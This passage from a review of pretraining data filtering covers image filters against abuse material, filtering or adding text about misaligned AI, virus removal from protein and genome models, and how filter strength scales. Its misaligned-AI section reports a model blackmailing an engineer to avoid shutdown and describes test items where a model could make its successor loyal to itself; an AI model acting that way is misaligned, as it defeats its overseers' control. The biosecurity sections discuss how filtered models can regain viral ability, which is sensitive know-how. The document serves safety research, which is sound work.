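Developers of language models filter sexual content too. *Command A* (2025), a report on a Cohere model, describes removing websites known for sexual content or the sexual exploitation of children, then using a classifier to remove other low-quality and sexual text. Both this model and the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* also received safety training after pretraining, so their final behaviour doesn't show how much the filters contribute.

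### When a model combines permitted concepts

Even if a filter removes every forbidden image, a model may still be able to generate one by combining elements of permitted images. This matters most for child sexual abuse material, because a model that has seen children and adult sexual content separately might combine them. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing images of children from datasets that contain adult sexual content, and several large companies have pledged to follow their recommendations.

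Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested this defence with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in captioned images. The best method found 94% of these images, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. They then trained image models from scratch on filtered data and had people judge the results. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but at most 12 prompts were still enough to produce it with high probability. Further training could restore the ability even after a perfect filter. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters of this kind give limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

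The filter also affected innocent requests. The models had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and were less likely to draw young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

A much broader filter can prevent such combinations. Creţu and colleagues point to an earlier image model whose developers removed all pictures of people from its training data and could not get it to draw people. It presumably could not produce abusive images of people either, but it would be useless for most of what people want from an image generator.

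A model's ability to combine concepts can also help its developer. In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained image models on forbidden pictures, but directed what was specific to the forbidden concept into a separate branch and then detached it. Like the modules in gradient routing, this is meant to keep the useful part of the hazardous data. In a small demonstration, they permitted the digits 0 to 4, forbade 5 to 9, and used thick strokes only for forbidden digits. After training, the model could draw a thick 4, which it had never seen, but not a 9.

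They repeated this with photographs, treating 131 kinds of dogs and related animals as permitted and 869 other classes as forbidden. The figures below, from one of their two architectures, show how often a classifier recognised the requested subject.

| Model | Permitted subjects | Forbidden subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on all images | 83% | 56% |
| Trained only on permitted images | 79% | 0% |
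| Trained with a detachable branch | 91% | 0% |

Filtering worked completely by this measure, with a small loss in permitted subjects. The detachable branch avoided that loss but may leave more forbidden content in the model. It scored 0.22 on a measure of how much of the variety in real forbidden images a model's pictures cover, compared with 0.05 for the filtered model. The test was easy for both methods because the researchers knew what every photograph showed. A developer who has to find the forbidden images automatically would face the detection errors that Creţu and colleagues measured.

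### Text about misaligned AI

If a prompt presents a raw language model as an AI assistant, the model's prediction of what comes next will depend on the text about AI in its training data. That text includes novels about murderous computers and research papers about AI systems that deceive their developers, so the model might predict that an AI assistant would deceive people and produce deceptive text as a result. Researchers call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment.

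In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pretraining text about AI on models with 6.9 billion weights. They used the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as a baseline and trained a second model without text about AI. Their blocklist covered general discussion of AI as well as hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, and it flagged 9.3% of the main corpus. They trained two more models on unfiltered text with about 1% synthetic documents added. One model's documents described AI systems that misbehaved in high-stakes situations, and the other's described systems that considered misbehaving but decided against it.

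The test has 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and similar material, and wrote synthetic documents about the situations in those questions. They based the other 1,503 on textbook chapters and wrote no synthetic documents for them. The table shows how often the raw models chose the misaligned answer. Choosing at random would give 50%.

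| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices, which is evidence that a filter can change a model's tendencies. It is weaker evidence that stories of misaligned AI cause those choices, because the blocklist also removed favourable and neutral discussion of AI. The filtered model may just have treated the assistant as an ordinary helpful character. Adding more text about misaligned AI had little effect on the questions from articles and none on those from textbooks. The filtered model also scored worse than the unfiltered one on traits such as psychopathy in a personality test. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI system should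 behave, so its answers were closer to random.

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The result for textbook questions shows that the model had not just memorised answers, although both sets of questions come from writing on AI safety and resemble each other. The model did about as well when the researchers added the good examples to filtered text as when they added them to unfiltered text, so filtering contributed little once the examples were there. Fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, was much less effective than documents about high-stakes decisions.

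The difference persisted after the models were trained as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about aligned AI. The model pretrained on extra stories of misaligned AI also chose it less often than the unfiltered model. This resembles the result for toxic text, and Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure again made the bad behaviour easier to train away.

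A developer can also add good examples late in training, whereas filtering would require pretraining from scratch. Models given the examples only in the last 1% of training chose the misaligned answer 15% of the time after further training, compared with 13% for models given them throughout. However, filtering did less harm to general ability. The average score on seven tests fell from 49% to 48% with filtering, and to between 45% and 47% with added examples. With only one training run per model, some of these differences may be due to chance.

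These models are too small for realistic tests of scheming, so the experiment measures which action they pick in a short scenario. Anthropic has since reported similar results on larger models. In one of its tests, a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. In *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026), Anthropic attributes this behavior mainly to the pretrained model and to later training that failed to correct it. In one experiment, it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on stories of AI systems behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of the values Anthropic wants it to have.

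The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) states the cause more firmly than the evidence allows. Anthropic found that a small-scale version of its usual safety training hardly reduced the behaviour, which suggests that the behaviour existed before that training. But it did not report retraining a model without the stories, which would test the claim directly. Its results support adding good examples, as does *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual fine-tuning, and found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values depending on those documents.

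Some researchers also propose filtering text about how developers evaluate and oversee AI systems.

### Is filtering better for knowledge than for propensities?

Several reviews from 2026 conclude that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower targets. Casper and colleagues write that filtering whole fields of science or engineering can give a model durable safeguards, but filtering for simpler propensities such as toxicity, or for niche scientific topics, does not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* makes a similar distinction between complex scientific knowledge and toxicity, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts broad fields of knowledge with narrower behaviours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports more optimistically that changes to pretraining data can build strong safeguards against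 both harmful capabilities and harmful propensities. This doesn't contradict the other reviews, because those changes include adding and rewriting text as well as filtering it.

The agreement between these reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely on many of the same experiments. The claim about knowledge rests mainly on *Deep Ignorance*, and another review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also cites that paper's fine-tuning results. The claim about toxicity rests largely on Li and colleagues and *Safety Pretraining*. Casper and O'Brien worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and one of the reviews.

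The experiments also measured different things. The knowledge experiments tested what a filtered model could still answer, while the toxicity experiments that count against filtering tested how the model behaved after further training. In raw models, filtering reduced toxicity as well. The knowledge experiments also covered broad subjects, while some of the behaviours were narrow, so breadth may explain part of the difference.

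The fairest available comparison is between *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining*, which used the same architecture, main web corpus and unfiltered baseline, and filtered out similar amounts of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strong biology filter cut the above-chance score on the multiple-choice test by 42%. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the AI filter cut misaligned choices by 31% on one set of questions and 45% on the other. Test scores and misaligned choices are too different to compare precisely, but these figures don't suggest that filters have no effect on propensities.

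The larger difference is in how well the alternatives to filtering work. Adding a small amount of text about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did. The nearest equivalent for knowledge, adding false biology to the corpus, gave no clear improvement over filtering. This makes sense because a model that has never read how a particular virus works can hardly work it out, whereas it can learn to be rude or dishonest from ordinary text. To avoid rudeness and dishonesty, it needs to recognise them and have a better example to follow.

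So the reviews are probably right that filtering is the better tool for knowledge, but saying that it doesn't work for propensities is too strong. Toxicity and misaligned choices in short scenarios are also only two of many propensities. A better test, which nobody seems to have published, would apply two equally broad filters to the same corpus, one for a subject and one for a behaviour, and compare the resulting models before and after identical further training.

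## Filtering the training data of protein and genome models

A text filter has to classify documents as hazardous or not from their content, and many of the errors in the text experiments come from that step. Databases of proteins and DNA usually record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer who wants to keep knowledge of viruses out of a biological model can drop the sequences labeled as viral without training a classifier. Biological models therefore offer a cleaner test of what filtering can do when the labels are good.

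### What the models learn

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. DNA is written with four letters. Protein language models usually learn by filling in gaps. For the ESM-2 family, the developer selects 15% of the positions, hides most of them, and trains the model to predict the original letters from the rest of the chain. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a genome language model, Evo 2, that learns by predicting the next letter of a DNA sequence, as a text model predicts the next token.

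The model gets no explanation of biology, but evolution has left a lot of information in the sequences. If hundreds of related proteins have the same amino acid at one position, most changes there probably stopped the protein from working. If two distant positions tend to change together, they often touch when the chain folds.

Researchers can use such a model to predict the effect of a mutation without training it for that purpose. They hide one position and compare the probabilities of the new and the original amino acid:

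score = log p(new) − log p(original).

Suppose the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.6 and two possible replacements 0.3 and 0.03. The replacements score −0.69 and −3.0, so the second should do more damage. Researchers then take a set of mutations whose effects have been measured in a laboratory and compare their ranking by score with their ranking by measured effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

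The same ability that makes protein and genome models useful for designing medicines could also help someone modify a pathogen. Developers often release these models with open weights, so they have to rely more on filtering the training data.

### Filtering by organism

A taxonomic filter removes sequences by their organism label. It needs almost no computation and can target any taxonomic group, whether one virus, one family of viruses, or all viruses. It also avoids the problem of mixed documents, because a viral protein isn't surrounded by harmless text.

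The labels are good but needed some manual correction. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) combined a public classification of organisms with a database of the hosts that each virus infects in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. To match the result to official lists of dangerous pathogens, they had to add nine groups and remove one false match. They also added three viruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record.

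A more basic limitation is that the label gives a sequence's origin, not what a model could learn from it. Maiwald and colleagues searched a database of about 50 million proteins and found 1.9 million non-viral entries similar to viral proteins, more than four times the number of viral entries. A filter that relies on the label alone leaves all of these in the corpus. Taxonomic labels are also less useful for DNA sequenced in bulk from seawater or animal guts, because the source of a fragment may be unknown. Such samples supplied 854 billion of the 8.8 trillion letters in Evo 2's training collection.

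### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 leave out

ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, learns from proteins' sequences, structures and functions. Its largest version has 98 billion weights, and EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes the release of ESM3-open, an open version with 1.4 billion. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers removed sequences unique to viruses from ESM3-open's training data, along with viral and non-viral sequences from the US government's Select Agents and Toxins List. EvolutionaryScale also filtered potentially harmful keywords out of the part of the model that describes a protein's function. The developers found that leaving out this data made the model much worse at predicting viral mutations but only a little worse on other proteins.

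Brixi and colleagues left the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi) out of Evo 2's training data. They kept phages, which infect bacteria. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the DNA of eukaryotic viruses, and its scores had no correlation with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses. When the team tried to make the model produce such proteins, the results were effectively random.

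Black and colleagues found much the same. They measured perplexity, which would be 4 for a model that gave all four DNA letters equal probability. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 had a median perplexity of 3.83 on 12 genomes of human viruses. They had shortened the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have made its predictions slightly worse. On one viral prediction task, the model did no better than chance.

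These results are consistent with the filter having worked, but nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, and such a model might also find viral sequences hard to predict. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 predicts phages better than eukaryotic viruses, which is some evidence against this explanation, although the two groups also differ in other ways.

### The same model with and without viruses

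Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained the missing comparison models for proteins. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and trained each model on about 315 billion tokens, mostly single amino acids. The corpus was UniRef50, a public collection that keeps one representative from each cluster of similar proteins. They made four filtered versions of it, each removing everything the narrower ones remove.

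| Filter | What it removes | Entries removed | Share of corpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human viruses | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Eukaryotic viruses | Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | Every viral protein | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Viruses and relatives | Every viral protein and similar non-viral ones | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

At the largest size, the researchers trained only the unfiltered model and those with the two broadest filters, bringing the total to 23 models. The forget domain is all viral proteins, and the retain domain is all other proteins. They also removed training sequences that closely matched the test proteins, to keep memorisation from inflating the test scores.

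They used three tests:

- **Hidden amino acids.** The researchers hid each amino acid in turn and measured the model's loss on it, using 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins.
- **Mutation effects.** They compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements from 217 experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins.
- **Contacts.** They tested whether the model's internal activity shows which amino acids touch in the folded protein, counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart. A simple classifier, fitted to 20 non-viral proteins, made the predictions for 1,403 viral proteins and as many non-viral ones.

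The table shows how the all-virus filter changed results on viral proteins, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. Contact precision is the share of predicted contacts that are real.

| Weights | Loss | Mutation correlation | Contact precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 | no clear drop |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 | no clear drop |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
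| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

A rise of 0.173 in loss means the filtered model typically assigns about 16% less probability to the right amino acid. The changes in mutation correlation are statistically significant only at the two largest sizes.

On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by no more than 0.008 and the mutation correlation by less than 0.009 at any size. Contact precision rose at three of the five sizes, by 0.6 to 0.7 points at the two largest. By these measures the filter is highly selective, more clearly so than most text filters. One reason may be that viruses make up under 1% of the corpus and, judging by these results, the model learns little about other proteins from them.

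The effect of filtering grows with model size, as it does in text models, because the unfiltered model improves faster on viruses than the filtered one. From 8 million to 3 billion weights, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral mutations, the filtered model improved 99% as much as the unfiltered one. The viral figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%. The interval for the non-viral figure is 96% to 103%.

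Longer training would probably widen the gap. In the 650-million-weight model with the broadest filter, the rise in viral loss grew from 0.058 after 25,000 steps to 0.147 after 150,000, when training stopped. The original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000 steps. However, Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model per setting. ESM-2 is also weaker on viral proteins than some other protein models, and filtering may reduce the performance of those models more.

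### Why one virus family accounts for most of the effect

In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for about 77.5% of the rise in viral loss from the all-virus filter, yet they made up only about 12,700 (3%) of the 434,907 viral entries in the corpus.

The main reason is that filtering can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned. The unfiltered model predicts retroviruses much better than any other virus family, with a loss of 1.05 compared with 1.64 for the next best. The filter tended to reduce performance more on families that the unfiltered model predicted well. It is less clear why the model learns retroviruses so well.

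The effect is larger because 926 of the 5,161 viral test proteins (18%) are retroviral. Judging by the figures, the loss rose by roughly 0.7 per retroviral protein and about 0.05 per other viral protein.

Mutation prediction has the same problem. The correlation fell by an average of 0.342 across six retrovirus experiments, and retroviruses are the only family for which the researchers are confident of any drop. The correlation fell almost as far for a second family, but that average covers only three experiments. It fell by 0.018 across nine experiments on the family that includes influenza.

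This weakens the headline result as evidence about safety. A small drop could mean that the unfiltered model knew little about those viruses, or that the filtered model learned the same things from other proteins. In both cases, the average is weak evidence of how well the filter works on a particular pathogen.

### Removing 42 times as much data

At 650 million weights, the human-virus filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries but raised the loss by 0.161, about 1.6 times as much. A possible reason appears in the next table, which divides the viral test proteins into five groups and shows the effect of the all-virus filter on each at the same model size.

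| Viral proteins tested | Number | Rise in loss | Share of total rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phages and unclassified viruses | 1,462 | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Other viruses of eukaryotes | 1,472 | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Other human viruses | 1,461 | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Pathogens on official control lists | 493 | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 | 0.3% |

Most of the rise comes from human viruses that are not on any control list, a group that includes the retroviruses. Even the narrowest filter removes this group, so it produces most of the rise. The broader filters mainly extend the removal to phages, viruses of other organisms and non-viral relatives, where the model had less ability to begin with.

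On the human viruses in the third row, the broadest filter still raised the loss by 0.098 more than the narrowest one, although both had removed all the proteins in that group from training, so the model must have learned something about them from their relatives. Larger models seem to learn more from relatives. Removing the non-viral relatives as well as all viruses added almost nothing to the loss at 8 million weights, 0.036 at 650 million and 0.086 at 3 billion, a third of the total effect at that size.

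The broadest filter hardly affected performance on non-viral proteins, so these measures give a developer little reason to choose a narrower one. But they count every loss of viral knowledge as a success, while vaccine designers need models that work well on viral proteins, and other researchers work with phages. The narrow filter does much less harm to their work. At 650 million weights, the two narrower filters mostly affected the families they removed and left the model's knowledge of other virus families largely intact.

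### What a model can learn from permitted data

The strongest challenge to these filters comes from Wei, Che and colleagues (2025). *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* presents a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applies it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The tests measure how well the model predicts viral sequences, the effects of 156,178 mutations in proteins from human viruses, and the virulence of influenza strains in mice.

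Evo 2's own probabilities predicted the effects of mutations poorly, with an average correlation of 0.034. Wei and colleagues then left the model unchanged and fitted a linear probe to predict the measured effects from its internal activity. The correlation rose to 0.159, close to that of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, which had trained on viral proteins. For virulence, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the measurements. They conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired some of the excluded knowledge during pretraining.

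That is plausible, since viruses use the same genetic code and the same amino acids as the organisms in the corpus. Evo 2 clearly contributes to the probe's success, but the raw figures overstate how much, because the probe also learns from labelled viral data. In the paper's control, the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model, reached a correlation of about 0.10 for mutations and 0.26 for virulence.

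The comparison with ESM-2 is also uneven, because Wei and colleagues scored that model using its own probabilities, without a probe. An unfiltered Evo 2 with a probe might have scored much higher than 0.159. Without that baseline, the experiment can show that some useful information remains in the filtered model, but not how much the filter removed.

Maiwald and colleagues measured what the filter removed, and their results also show that some of what a model learns from permitted data carries over to viral proteins. In the larger models, filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's fitness, meaning how well it does its job, more than predictions of its stability. That could be because proteins stay folded by much the same rules in all organisms. The comparison is tentative, however, because only six of the viral experiments measured stability.

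In another experiment, they trained the largest filtered model further, using only laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also gained from this training, so the filtered model still trailed it by 0.091, down from 0.116. However, the filtered model's absolute performance did not stay at the low level that had seemed safe.

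Their contact test is the closest equivalent to the probes on Evo 2. They fitted its classifier only to non-viral proteins, so it could not add any knowledge of viruses. The filtered models still did worse on viral proteins, which suggests that filtering weakens the models' internal representations as well as their direct predictions. However, the drop was small, and contacts are structural features, which should be the easiest to learn from other proteins.

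Evolutionary distance probably explains much of the remaining difference. When Wei and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on some viruses, the improvement carried over to another species in the same genus but only weakly, if at all, to another genus in the same family. Maiwald and colleagues likewise found little transfer between virus families. Removing one species but leaving its close relatives should therefore achieve little, and removing whole families should work better. Even a broad filter gives open-weight models limited protection, because further training on the removed proteins restores the lost performance with little compute.

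### From benchmark scores to harm

Neither study measured whether a model could help someone cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues say their scores are proxies and that no benchmark yet connects a change in loss or correlation to biological risk. Wei and colleagues call the correlations they found for mutations modest and do not consider Evo 2's current abilities readily exploitable. Both studies tested prediction but not the design of new sequences, which may matter more.

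Average scores may also be the wrong measure. Black and colleagues point out that failure matters much less in misuse than in medicine, because an attacker loses little from a useless design. A model that is nearly always wrong about viruses but occasionally produces a design that is both viable and new could be more dangerous than one with better average predictions. The researchers propose tests sensitive enough to rule out a particular harm, and suggest confirming predictions in secure laboratories with safe biological stand-ins.

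## How filter strength changes with model size

In the protein models, filtering out viruses harmed viral predictions more as model size increased. Studies of text models have found the same trend. This is encouraging because frontier models are far larger than any model used in a careful, published test of a filter. But the strength of the trend depends on the measure. The most striking figure, Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold compute slowdown, comes from a measure that turns fairly small differences in loss into very large numbers.

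### Deriving the compute slowdown

A language model's loss usually falls along a smooth curve as its developer spends more compute on training. Some of the loss never disappears, because no model can predict every next word with certainty. The rest, called the reducible loss, roughly follows a power law. Suppose the reducible loss on forget-domain text is

A·C^(−a) without the filter and B·C^(−b) with it,

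where C is the training compute. A larger exponent means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. To find the slowdown for a filtered model trained with compute C, we need the compute C′ at which an unfiltered model has the same loss:

A·C′^(−a) = B·C^(−b), so C′ = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a).

The slowdown is the ratio of the two:

C / C′ = (B/A)^(1/a) · C^(1 − b/a).

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the slowdown is the same at every scale. If b is below a, the filtered models improve more slowly and the slowdown grows with compute. If b is above a, the slowdown shrinks as compute increases.

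The slowdowns can be so large because of the factor (B/A)^(1/a). In a hypothetical case where a and b are both 0.05, the loss ratio is raised to the 20th power. A filter that makes the loss 1.2 times as high then causes a slowdown of 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38, and one that makes it 1.56 times as high causes a slowdown of about 7,300. With such a small exponent, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, so offsetting even a modest increase in loss takes many doublings.

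Suppose the unfiltered model has a loss of 2.5, all of it reducible. It then typically gives the right token a probability of about 8%. The weaker filter lowers this to 5%, and the stronger one to 2%. The fourfold drop from the stronger filter is a real loss of ability, but it is much further from complete ignorance than a reader might assume from the figure "7,300 times".

Large slowdowns are also sensitive to the assumed irreducible loss. If 1.0 of the 2.5 loss were irreducible, and the unfiltered curve had the same slope at that point, the slowdown would fall from 38 to 32 for the weaker filter and from 7,300 to about 2,700 for the stronger one.

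### What the three main studies measured

Three studies have trained filtered and unfiltered models over a wide range of sizes. The compute ranges in the table are estimates based on the number of weights and training tokens.

| Study | Weights | Range of training compute | Runs per setting | Measure of the filter's effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion, six sizes | 900-fold | apparently one | Compute slowdown relative to smaller unfiltered models |
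| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion, seven sizes | 10,000-fold | three below 2 billion weights, one at 2 and 5 billion | Compute ratio relative to an earlier point in training an unfiltered model of the same size |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion, five sizes | 375-fold | one | Differences in loss and test scores |

Rathi and Radford plotted the unfiltered models' medical loss against compute on logarithmic axes, joined the points with straight lines, and read off the compute at which an unfiltered model would match each filtered model's loss. They assumed no irreducible loss. At 1.8 billion weights, reaching the same medical loss took about 30 times as much compute with the document filter as without filtering, and over 7,000 times as much with token removal. Both filters became more effective as the models grew, so the filtered models' medical loss fell more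 slowly with compute than the unfiltered models' did.

The 30-fold figure is the more reliable of the two. It means that the document-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with some 330 million weights, which is well inside the tested range. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million weights, but the smallest in the series has 61 million. Rathi and Radford therefore seem to have extended the line down to about an eighth of the compute of their smallest model, so the exact 7,000-fold figure deserves little confidence. The slowdown still exceeds 900-fold if the largest model, after token removal, predicts medical text worse than an unfiltered model about one thirtieth its size.

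Roland and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size. They measured the unfiltered model's loss about 100 times during training and fitted

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and s₀ adjusts the start of the curve. They then found the step at which this model had matched the filtered model's final loss. This measure tends to give smaller slowdowns than Rathi and Radford's. A large model stopped early is an inefficient way to reach a high loss, since a smaller model trained to completion would get there with less compute. The two sets of numbers are therefore not comparable, although both show the effect of filtering growing with size.

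Roland and colleagues' trend could be exaggerated because, below 5 billion weights, they grouped different kinds of text into training updates differently for the filtered and unfiltered models. When they trained an unfiltered 200-million-weight model with the filtered models' method, its compute ratio fell to 0.95 on general text and 0.76 on specialised text. Roland and colleagues expect this effect to increase with model size. The difference in grouping probably explains little of the trend, though, because the filtered models had no labelled text on the removed subjects to group badly, and their performance on general text held up. The 5-billion-weight models didn't have this problem, but there is only one run of each.

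### Is it the size of the model or the amount of text?

In both text studies, larger models also trained on more text. Roland and colleagues kept each labelled subject at 0.25% of the corpus, so the smallest unfiltered model trained on about 2.4 million tokens per subject and the largest on about 250 million. A filter might look stronger on larger models partly because it removes more text from their training data.

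There may not be another 250 million tokens to find about a narrow hazard. Once a corpus contains nearly everything written about the hazard, a larger unfiltered model can train on more text about it only by repeating documents. The filter's effect might then grow more slowly with model size than it did in these experiments.

Maiwald and colleagues separated the effect of model size from that of the amount of training data by training every protein model on the same 315 billion tokens. The filter's effect still grew with model size, so size alone can increase it, at least for proteins. From 35 million parameters upwards, each four- to fivefold increase in model size added about 0.05 to the filter-induced rise in loss on viral proteins.

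Filter strength also increased with more training. Over the last third of training at 650 million weights, the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins fell by 0.037, while the most heavily filtered model's fell by only 0.010. The filtered model had apparently already learned most of what it could about viruses from the remaining proteins.

Roland and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for text. A small model gets better at predicting a virology paper mostly by learning grammar and common words, which it can learn equally well from other text. A larger model already knows these, so more of its further improvement has to come from learning virology, which a filtered model can't do. The researchers present this as speculation, but it fits the protein results and their finding that filtering mainly makes technical terms harder to predict. It also implies that this mechanism can't strengthen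 the filter any further once nearly all the improvement comes from learning the subject itself.

### Loss gaps, slowdowns and test scores

The loss gap between filtered and unfiltered models can shrink while the slowdown grows. In the earlier invented example, the unfiltered model has a loss of 2.5 and the filtered one 3.0. If a is 0.05 and b is 0.045, using 1,000 times the compute lowers the losses to 1.77 and 2.20. The gap narrows from 0.50 to 0.43, but the slowdown doubles from 38 to 76. Researchers could therefore correctly report that the filter's effect had weakened or strengthened, depending on which measure they used.

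The published results on document filters may look inconsistent because they use different measures. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the loss gap from the document filter on medical answers showed no clear trend with model size, while the slowdown from Rathi and Radford's document filter grew over a similar range of sizes. Both can be true, because a constant gap is a larger fraction of the total loss when the total is smaller. The loss gap from Glarou and Jaggi's token filter did grow with model size.

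Test scores can follow a third pattern. On a hard exam, small models guess even when their training data covers the subject, so filtering has no visible effect. The effect appears once the unfiltered model is large enough to pass, and it would disappear again if the filtered model also passed at some larger size.

The protein models show the beginning of this pattern. Filtering raised loss on viral proteins at every model size, but it clearly worsened mutation prediction only at the two largest. For predicting which parts of a protein touch, the drop in performance on viral proteins relative to non-viral ones grew by about 1.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in weights. The statistical tests by Maiwald and colleagues account for variation between proteins but not between training runs, so retraining the same model might give a somewhat different slope.

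There is almost no comparable evidence for text models. Rathi and Radford report exam scores only for their largest models, and O'Brien and colleagues trained models of a single size. The claim that filtering works better on larger text models therefore rests almost entirely on loss measurements.

For safety, the filtered model's absolute ability matters more than any of these comparisons. A constant slowdown only delays an ability. If an unfiltered model needs 10²¹ operations to pass a virology exam, a filtered model with a 30-fold slowdown needs 3 × 10²². Mohri and colleagues put the largest training runs so far at around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. With a 30-fold slowdown, a model trained at that scale would still know as much about the filtered subject as an unfiltered model trained with 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over 500 times the compute of a *Deep Ignorance* model.

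A 7,000-fold slowdown would leave the frontier model with the knowledge of an unfiltered model trained with about 7 × 10²² FLOP, only twice the compute of a *Deep Ignorance* model. So whether a filter would meaningfully limit a frontier model depends on which slowdown applies at that scale. The calculation assumes that the slowdown stays constant and that models with the same loss on a subject have about the same knowledge of it. Neither assumption is well supported for such a large extrapolation.

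### Learning from what the filter misses

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could be U-shaped, with filtering becoming more effective up to some model size and then less effective. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples the filter misses. It might also learn one from a few examples in its prompt, which a search tool could supply.

If a hazard makes up one token in a thousand, the roughly 36 billion tokens used to train Rathi and Radford's largest model would contain 36 million hazardous tokens. A filter that misses 1% of them would leave 360,000. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain 15 billion hazardous tokens, and the same filter would leave 150 million. A model trained on the larger corpus after filtering would therefore be exposed to about four times as much hazardous text as one trained on the smaller corpus without filtering. Much of this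 text would repeat the same facts, but a fact only has to get through the filter once for the model to have a chance of learning it.

Missing a fixed share of hazardous text would not by itself make a filter's slowdown shrink as models grow. Suppose a model's knowledge of the hazard depended only on how much hazardous text it had read, and a filter missed a tenth of that text. The filtered model would know as much as an unfiltered model trained on a tenth of the corpus. If the unfiltered model also had a tenth of the weights, it would use a hundredth of the compute, so the slowdown would be 100 at every scale. For the slowdown to shrink, larger models would have to learn more than smaller ones from each missed document, or infer more from permitted text.

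Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which need fewer examples to learn something, require increasingly thorough filters. None of the three main studies tested this directly, because none varied filter recall and model size together up to large sizes. Rathi and Radford's experiments with deliberately wrong labels come closest, but their models had at most 521 million parameters.

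The overall trends are the best evidence against a reversal at small scale. These filters were imperfect, especially the one used by Roland and colleagues, which left any web pages about cybersecurity or nuclear physics in the corpus. If larger models were already offsetting a filter by learning much more from what it missed, the compute ratio on the removed subjects should have risen. Instead, it fell as models grew to 5 billion weights. Leakage also fell with size in the tiny gradient-routing models trained on children's stories.

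### Inferring what the filter removed

Even a filter with perfect recall leaves text from which a model might infer some of the removed facts. Casper and colleagues cite several lines of research suggesting that language models can combine separate pieces of training text into general knowledge that no single piece states. They ask whether unsafe abilities could emerge this way from data that passed a filter.

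A reader of *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* made a blunter version of this objection, arguing that a model so easily kept from dangerous knowledge can't be very smart, because one that knew plenty of chemistry and biology should be able to generalise to the rest.

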